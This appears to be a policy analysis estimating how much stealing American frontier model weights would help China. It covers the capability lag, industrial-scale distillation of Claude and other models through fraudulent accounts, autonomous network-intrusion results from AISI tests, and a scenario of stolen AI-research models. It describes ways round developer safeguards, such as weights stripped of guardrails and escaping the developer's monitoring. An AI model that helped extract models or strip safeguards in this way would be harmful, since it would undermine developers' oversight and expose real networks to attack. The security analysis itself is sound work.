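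AISI also found that the gap was narrowing, at least in cyber. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind on its tests, while those it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind. It warned that this did not show whether open models could soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Shortly afterwards, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.

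The most optimistic figure for China comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which reported in October that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure compares DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1, with Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4. However, a gap in test scores doesn't measure how many months behind the Chinese models are. If a test has become easy for the leading models, their scores will be close even when one of them is much better at hard problems.

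Other evidence suggests a widening gap. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on its index. By May 2026, the average lag since January was four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on two newer tests, of about seven months on furniture assembly in September and six to seven months on cyber in October. The change may be due as much to the tests as to the models. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Tang Jie of Zhipu had said earlier in the year that the gap might actually be widening.

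The same gap in scores can correspond to quite different lags in time, because the frontier advances in jumps. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to a gap of about eight points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by roughly eight points, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

The trend is therefore unclear, but nearly all the independent tests put China behind. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown China behind, while commentators have kept describing it as catching up. If the true lag is four to nine months and deploying a stolen model widely takes two months, stealing the best American model on the day of its release would save China two to seven months.

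That range could be too low for today's models, because it is measured only from models that Chinese developers have already matched. If the new limits on rented chips slow them down, they may take longer to match the next ones.

### How much of the catching up is independent

A developer that releases a product four months after a rival may have learned part of the answer from that rival, so the gap doesn't show that it needed four months to make the discovery on its own.

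Researchers take some algorithmic knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI gives moves from OpenAI to Mistral as an example, and such moves must be part of why American labs stay so close together. They probably explain less of China's progress. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

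Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism that transformers are based on could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Rivals can learn a good deal from a finished product alone. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several others ran soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Once a company shows that an approach works, its competitors can put their best people on it without fear of wasting a year. They can also study the product's answers and speed for clues about its design, or copy some of its abilities through distillation. Some of the convergence may also come from undetected thefts.

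Some discoveries would have spread without theft. Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, it had published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning and hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for this kind of work. By mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was publishing research on letting models think for longer. A good competitor could have made considerable progress from this public information alone.

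Suppose, though, that a rival would take 12 months to work out a method alone, but only five if it hears rumours and hires a few people who know something about it. With an absorption time of three months, stealing the complete method saves the rival two months if it still has those sources, and nine if the developer has cut them off.

This weakens the claim that theft is unnecessary because rivals soon catch up. The claim may be true of a company whose secrets leak constantly, since a spy there would only collect what rivals were about to learn by other means. But that doesn't justify the company being lax about leaks in general. If it stops the ordinary leaks, its remaining secrets also become more worth stealing.

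Security measures can do much less to hide what a product reveals. As long as companies sell their best models, competitors will learn on the day of release what is possible.

### Secrets that held until release

According to an unconfirmed account from an anonymous source, OpenAI was quite successful at keeping the method behind o1 secret until it released the model. OpenAI reportedly had the main improvements for some time before then, and its employees assumed that other leading companies had made similar progress. Those companies were well behind, even though journalists had written about the project and rumours had presumably circulated for months. They had not tried very hard to copy it because they did not know how good the results were until they could use the model.

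This account is second-hand and therefore weak evidence, but it fits the rumour about Anthropic. A lab that could reproduce o1's reasoning in two weeks evidently had the people and tools to do it earlier. It may have lacked only the knowledge that the method was worth the effort.

If that is right, the four months between o1 and R1 are a poor measure of how long the secret could have lasted. Suppose a company discovers a method and uses it internally for nine months before releasing a product, which a rival matches five months later. A thief who needs three months to absorb the method would save two months by stealing it on release day and 11 months by stealing it on the day of discovery.

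The same applies to whole models. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had finished training Mythos 114 days before it released Fable. They cite these delays to show that safety testing is not a new reason for American companies to release models late. The delays also mean that release dates can understate an American lead. If an American company releases its model four months after training, and a Chinese company releases a comparable one six months later but only one month after training, the Chinese company finished training nine months after the American one.

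Outsiders rarely know how long Chinese companies wait before releasing a model, and China may have stronger models than its open-weight releases suggest. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024. American companies could also keep their strongest models to themselves or limit them to selected customers. A rival would then have no product to learn from, and a theft could save it far more time than the lags outsiders can measure.

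## What copying through model outputs has achieved so far

A developer can learn a lot from a rival's model through distillation, which means asking it millions of questions and training on the answers. American agencies say that Chinese companies have done this since at least late 2024. Distillation gives a rival less than the weights would, but no state is known to have used stolen frontier weights, so it is the best available test of how much access to a frontier model helps. Distillation probably cuts the compute needed to match an existing model several-fold, yet Chinese models still lag behind the best American ones.

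### How one model learns from another's answers

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In that original form, the new model (the student) learns to match all the probabilities of the stronger model (the teacher). If the teacher gives "river" a 70 percent chance of coming next and "stream" 30 percent, the student learns both numbers from one example. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

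> loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for each token × log of the student's probability for it)

Customers of a commercial model usually see only the text, so an outsider has to train the student on whichever token the teacher chose:

> loss = −log(student's probability for the token the teacher chose)

One answer would then teach the student only that "river" came next, and the student would need many answers to learn how likely "stream" was. Epoch AI notes that this second method isn't strictly distillation, though almost everyone calls it that.

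Copying can start with a small amount of text. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Qwen had already learned languages and the facts of chemistry in pre-training, the long first stage of training on a large part of the internet. The new examples were far too few to teach such things and could only improve how Qwen used what it had learned.

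A strong model can also act as a teacher by grading a student model's repeated attempts at a hard problem. Training then reinforces the successful ones. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the example of converting a large program into another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge whether every feature still works.

Copying through outputs does not transfer the teacher model itself. The copier still needs its own pre-trained model, training chips, and systems in which the student model can practise by trial and error. It also gets only the outputs it thinks to ask for. Toner told the Senate that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own work, but not steal an entire model.

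### The allegations and China's reply

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the most detailed company account, reports that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three wanted to copy Claude's skill at reasoning, coding or using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind them. The same month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models (Defense One, 2026).

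In a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. But he wrote that developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the result, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the copies do not replicate the full capabilities of the originals.

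The alleged scale of distillation then grew quickly. Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly distilling its models through 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*). In September it said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

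On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also said DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it obtained this way (Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*). They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy (SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

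China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Most of the reply defends distillation rather than denying that the six companies did what the agencies describe. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but had made no firm commitment.

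Moonshot gave a more specific denial after a White House official accused it of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. It said K3's gains came from changes to the architecture. The accusation and Moonshot's explanation could both be partly true, since a company can improve its model's design and also train it on the outputs of another company's model.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence of copying, because the companies making the accusations hold the records. One independent method compares the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. Its results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence, and says it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

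### How much compute distillation saves

The clearest numbers come from DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
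|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to its teacher. The smallest solved most of the MATH problems but scored little better on GPQA than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the saving varies so much between the two tests, it is a poor guide to a model's general ability.

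Evidence on broader ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so it can explain at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time. But the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Distillation would also work less well for outsiders, who lack OpenAI's complete access to the larger models.

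Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Frontier effective compute grows roughly 15-fold a year, so a threefold reduction equals about five months of progress and a sixfold reduction about eight. If Chinese developers get a benefit of that size, they would be well over half a year behind without it, and perhaps more than a year.

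The labs copying model outputs have collected enough text for distillation. MiniMax alone may have taken 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute estimates that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. If the nearly 200 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September were similar in length, they would total 2 to 5 trillion tokens, which is no longer small even compared with the data used in a pre-training run.

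How much a company copies is a poor guide to how good its models are. DeepSeek made less than 1 percent of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February, and two months later CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be the best Chinese model it had compared. DeepSeek may have copied more from other companies, whose traffic Anthropic can't see. Even so, DeepSeek looks more like a company with good engineers than one that depends on Claude.

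Toner argues that several other factors matter at least as much as distillation, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. She adds that public information does not show how much distillation contributes. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed that, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed.

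CNAS mostly agrees with the official. It argues that these companies are skilled, well funded and in a fiercely competitive market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to copy on this scale without much benefit. But copying is cheap, which weakens the argument. At RAND's old figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, Lambert's upper estimate of 400 billion tokens would cost $2 million. Even at ten times that price, a company with a hardware budget in the hundreds of millions might think a modest improvement worth paying for.

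CNAS is right that measuring how much copying has helped would be very hard. Someone would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the copied answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of copying either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science, which may be because those skills are easy to copy or because Chinese companies work hardest on the skills that customers pay for.

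The closest thing to an experiment began in late 2026, when American companies got better at blocking distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the new safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year. Another source said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. So far, the safeguards seem to have contributed to a delay of a month or two at Z.ai, and Moonshot's switch to other companies' models shows how hard it is to remove the benefit of distillation entirely.

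Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to hurt interim releases most, because distillation mainly helps with post-training. He thinks limits on rented chips will do more to delay flagship models, which need large pre-training runs (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). The first results don't fit his forecast neatly, since Z.ai released an interim model, GLM-5.4, in late November while its flagship was delayed. But this evidence covers only one company and a few weeks, and the chip rule took effect in the same month.

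### Whether stopping it would give America a lead of one to two years

Anthropic claims the United States could gain much more. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, says that American models are at least several months ahead, and that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stopped both distillation and evasion of the chip controls.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the paper recommends tighter export controls, a law that makes distillation attacks clearly illegal, and government help in selling American AI abroad, each of which would benefit Anthropic's business. That is a reason to check the reasoning, but the paper gives no calculation for the figure of 12 to 24 months.

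It argues that Chinese developers have talent, energy and data but too few chips, and that they have stayed close to American ones by getting around the chip controls and copying American models. If both routes closed, the shortage of chips would fully constrain them. The gap would then grow, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and developers increasingly use AI models to help build the next ones.

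We can roughly estimate the first part by starting with the present lag of about four to nine months. Losing a three- to sixfold saving from distillation would add five to eight months. Losing all rented and smuggled chips, which make up nearly half of China's compute by the Institute for Progress's estimates, would add almost three more. The total is about 12 to 20 months, close to Anthropic's range.

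However, this calculation makes every assumption in Anthropic's favour: that Chinese developers now get the full benefit Epoch AI thinks possible, that American companies block all of it, and that no smuggled or rented chips get through. It also ignores how the Chinese companies would respond. They could pay experts to write training examples, or learn from whichever Chinese company still had good data. If the crackdown removed half of each advantage, the lag would be nearer 8 to 14 months.

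If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lead of 24 months, the top of the range, means a 225-fold gap. The paper cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if the controls tighten. At that growth rate, an 11-fold gap alone is worth less than 11 months. Most of the rest would have to come from better methods, or from AI speeding up American research much more than Chinese research. So a lead of about a year seems possible if both routes really are closed, while a two-year lead depends on a feedback effect that Anthropic asserts but doesn't measure.

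### What the weights would add

Chinese models have lagged throughout this period of large-scale copying, so access to a model's answers has not been enough to erase the American lead. But the lag doesn't show that distillation works badly, because a copier can't start until the original is available, usually at its release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a company that quick spent a month collecting answers and three months training and testing, even a perfect copy would come out four months after the original.

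A thief with the weights would not have to wait for any of that. Once it got them running, it would have the model at full quality, including all the factual knowledge and unusual skills that distillation tends to lose. It could also distil the model much more easily. American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning to make distillation harder, but someone running the weights can read all of it, along with the probability of every token. The developer could no longer block accounts or degrade the answers.

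The thief could also generate plenty of answers. Lambert estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the three companies in Anthropic's February account. A thousand H100s running a model the size of Mistral Large 4 could produce that many in one to two and a half days. A model with ten times as many active parameters would take 9 to 23 days. Stolen weights can therefore also help the thief train its next model on as many answers as its chips can generate.

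How much a thief gains from stolen weights depends on what it could already get by distillation. A company that copies a released model well gets many of the model's most useful skills within months, so the weights would mostly save it time and fill in the gaps. Distillation doesn't work on a model that the developer keeps to itself. Better defences against distillation would make the models that companies sell harder to copy too, so their weights would be more worth stealing.

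## Stolen models in cyber operations

Cyber operations are currently the strongest case that stealing a model would matter. Developers now withhold their best hacking models from most customers, so a rival can't freely use them or copy them through distillation. A spy agency that stole one could start using it as soon as it was running, and would need only a few copies because it wouldn't be serving the public. A lead of a few months, which might matter little to a chatbot company, would be long enough to break into many networks before their owners fixed the flaws.

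### What the restricted models can do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on the model. In the first, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden marker. It succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

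The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network. It takes 32 steps, from looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished in six of ten. However, the network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

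OpenAI made a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra in September. Under its safety rules, a model is "Critical" in cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra is the first model the company has put at this level. It scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. While working on that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

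OpenAI was judging its own model, and an outside evaluator was more reserved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security research firm Irregular, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was also hardly better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at evasion, which matters to a spy who wants to stay in a network unnoticed. It scored 52 percent to Sol's 51.

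The newest result comes from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that AISI spent five months building, with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had got through in all 23 runs they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. The network again had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

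AISI ran this test with the models' safeguards switched off. Those safeguards offer some protection against an attacker who is a paying customer, but a thief would remove them. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI on the obstacles a real attacker would face: the developer's safeguards and monitoring, the need to get into the network, and any security team on watch. A thief with the weights avoids the first obstacle but still has to get into the network and escape detection.

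Chips would hardly limit the number of attempts. A thousand H100s could produce enough tokens for about 2,400 median runs a day if Astra were the size of Mistral Large 4, or about 240 if it had ten times as many active parameters.

### Why China has more reason to steal

Lohn thinks China's incentive to steal American AI has grown partly because the leading models now help in cyber operations. He mentions the company XBow, whose AI system found more security flaws in 2025 than any human on a leaderboard of people who report them for payment. A state that finds a flaw first can exploit it until someone fixes it.

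His argument that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it can do is weaker than it was in April, because AISI has since published detailed results and Engadget notes that public versions of the Astra models exist, with guardrails. But AISI's results come from invented networks. A Chinese general would want to know whether the model could break into his own networks, and he would need a copy without the guardrails to find out.

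Lohn also points out that the developers hold thousands of newly discovered flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic had not released its full list because it too was overwhelmed by the number. Such a list may be the most practical thing to steal, since it needs no chips and experienced hackers could start using it the same day. But it loses value as companies fix the flaws, while a stolen model can keep finding new ones.

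Secrecy is another reason. Lohn doesn't list it, but his evidence supports it. He describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, to attack real victims with fairly ordinary tools. Americans know about this because the attacker used Anthropic's models. If the attacker had run a stolen copy on its own chips, Anthropic would have had no traffic to examine or account to close.

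### What a state can do without stealing

A state can also download a model that is nearly as good as a stolen one. In AISI's tests up to July, the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. The Last Ones shows this gap more concretely.

| Model | Date | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 |
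| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | Closed | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 |
| Most capable American models | Tested by July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 got about as far in an attack on a weakly defended network as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so a state could already download a model that sometimes takes over such a network by itself.

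GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, seems even closer to Mythos Preview. When Anthropic tested it on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it produced 50 working attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to the Bulgarian news report *Нов китайски AI модел показва опасен потенциал за откриване на слабости*. The report adds that copies with the safeguards removed appeared online within days of the tests. On this evidence, stealing Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it would have put the thief about four months ahead of anyone relying on downloadable models.

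But Mythos Preview was no longer the best model. When UK AISI and CAISI ran a similar test in July, the best American models took full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. GLM-5.3 also did much worse on longer attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, while Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, not quite identical assessment. The article also cites an American government estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind.

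Open models do best against ordinary targets. A Security, an Israeli company, planted flaws in web applications and had several models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws, more than any of the five American models in the comparison. It cost $0.81 per flaw found, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). This was one vendor's test, and the costs left out part of the work, but there is also some supporting evidence from real networks. The security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies (Metz, *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*).

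States also have skilled people. The operations Lohn lists, including the theft of American government personnel records, did not depend on today's models. He says most major past intrusions involved basic lapses such as default passwords. If an agency's staff can already exploit such lapses, a stolen model would mainly let it attack many more targets at once.

So the stolen model should matter most against targets that are too well protected for free models and too numerous or difficult for the agency's own staff, but that Astra can still break into. There may be many of these. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could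 break into some share of British company networks on their own. He also warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

Defenders can use the same models, usually with the developer's help. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. But Lohn told the commission that getting a fix, or patch, into real systems is often harder than finding the flaw. Some systems are difficult to shut down or restart, and a patch occasionally crashes the computer it was meant to protect. AI systems were already reporting so many flaws that some software maintainers had stopped paying for reports.

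### Attacks since April 2026

In April, Lohn judged that AI's boost to China's ability to break into networks was "more hypothetical than realized". AI-assisted attacks in general, however, are already happening. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a May report by Google about criminals who were preparing a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that AI had helped them develop the exploit.

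Separate AI-assisted attacks later hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The British victim was the Department for Work and Pensions. Five days into the disruption, millions of benefit recipients still could not use many of its online services, and the government had not said who was responsible (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

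None of these accounts implicates China or mentions stolen weights. They suggest that Lohn's cautious description of AI-assisted hacking is out of date, but they don't show how much AI has helped Chinese intrusions or that hackers need stolen models. RUSI says that most documented criminal use of AI up to September involved closed models run by their own developers.

### How long the advantage lasts

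The benefit of a stolen model against a particular flaw begins when the model finds it. The benefit ends when the thief's own models could have found the flaw, or when someone fixes it, whichever comes first:

> length of advantage = earlier of (own models catch up, flaw fixed) − date the stolen model finds the flaw

Suppose a state steals a restricted model on the day of its release, gets a few copies running in two weeks, and uses them to find a serious flaw by the end of the first month. Its own models would take five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range, to match the stolen one. If nobody else finds the flaw, the theft has given the state four and a half months to exploit it.

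A defender with the same model might find the flaw on the same day and tell the software's maker. People who find flaws usually give the maker 90 days before telling the public. The attacker's advantage lasts three months if the maker takes all of that time to release a patch and its customers install it immediately, but only a week if everyone acts within a week. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

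Customers who install the patch late remain exposed, but the stolen model matters less once the patch is out. Lohn points out that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it, and that AI makes this faster. A state could probably do this with its own models, since GLM-5.3 was almost as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting known flaws. A hospital that takes another four months to install the patch is in danger the whole time, but for most of that time many attackers can exploit the flaw, not only the one with the stolen model.

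The stolen model may also find new flaws after companies fix the old ones, so the overall advantage can last until the thief's own models catch up. If catching up takes four to seven months, as AISI estimates, and getting the stolen model running takes two weeks, the advantage lasts three and a half to six and a half months. It can be worth much less if defenders find most of the flaws first.

The advantage from a theft also depends on how much better the thief's tools are during those months. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months would let the thief complete tasks roughly two to three times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend, so the difference could now be larger.

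The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, they would arrive between January and March. Stealing a model would give the thief a longer lead over those who rely on open models if open models can't repeat the latest jumps in capability, which AISI does not rule out.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get something similar. A theft on release day would remove most of that time, at least against the thief. A theft before release would be worse. If a state stole a model three months before release, its advantage could last six and a half to nine and a half months, and until release few defenders outside the developer would have the model. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National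 Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, also sees the theft of unreleased models as the real risk, but because it argues that they are the frontier of American AI and could strengthen China's military, economy and AI research.

The access and files the thief gains in those months can outlast the model's lead. A patch closes the way in, but it does not necessarily remove an intruder who is already inside, and it cannot recover stolen files.

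## Stolen models that do AI research

A state would gain more from stealing a model that can do AI research than one that can only hack, because the model could help build better ones. But AI research also requires chips. A thief with a fifth of the developer's computing power could catch up by stealing such a model, yet by a rough calculation the developer would be more than six months ahead again within a year.

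### What the thief would gain

A thief learns little from an ordinary model's weights about how to build the next model, but a stolen model that speeds up research could write training code, work out why a training run had stalled and suggest the next experiment. The thief could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and would also gain some of the tacit knowledge that documents leave out.

Models are already good at getting other people's research to work, which is one thing a thief would need them to do. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. A lab's stolen code would be much larger and messier than the code behind one paper, so these results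 are only weak evidence of how well a model could reproduce stolen methods.

Models may also be acquiring research taste, which spies can hardly copy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of its own Claude models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025.

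An internal model might even reveal its developer's secrets. Google's engineers use an assistant that the company trained on its proprietary data and does not sell, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Anyone who stole such a model could ask it about Google's methods, though it is unclear how much it could reproduce accurately.

The thief would still need skilled people. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a job:

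> overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (human share + AI share ÷ AI speed-up)

If AI does 80 percent of the work 20 times as fast, the whole job goes about four times as fast. If the thief's staff take twice as long as the developer's over the remaining 20 percent, the job goes only about 2.3 times as fast. A stolen model that can do AI research therefore eases the expertise bottleneck but doesn't remove it.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

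The most detailed account of such a theft is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story written as a forecast. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, month by month. It uses a research multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up their algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of 3, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

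In the AI 2027 scenario, China starts about six months behind the leading US company, OpenBrain. China's leaders think they can steal OpenBrain's weights perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They could take Agent-1, which makes AI research 50% faster, or wait for a better model and risk being locked out. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of research. Russia also tries to steal the weights but fails. It does steal algorithmic secrets, but gets little use from them because it has no notable AI project of its own.

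By August, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. But OpenBrain has used Agent-2 to build a better model, and AI now makes its algorithmic progress 25 times faster than human researchers alone could, compared with 10 times faster at DeepCent. DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain and works at about half the pace. At these rates, a two-month lag is equivalent to 20 to 50 months of algorithmic progress by human researchers alone.

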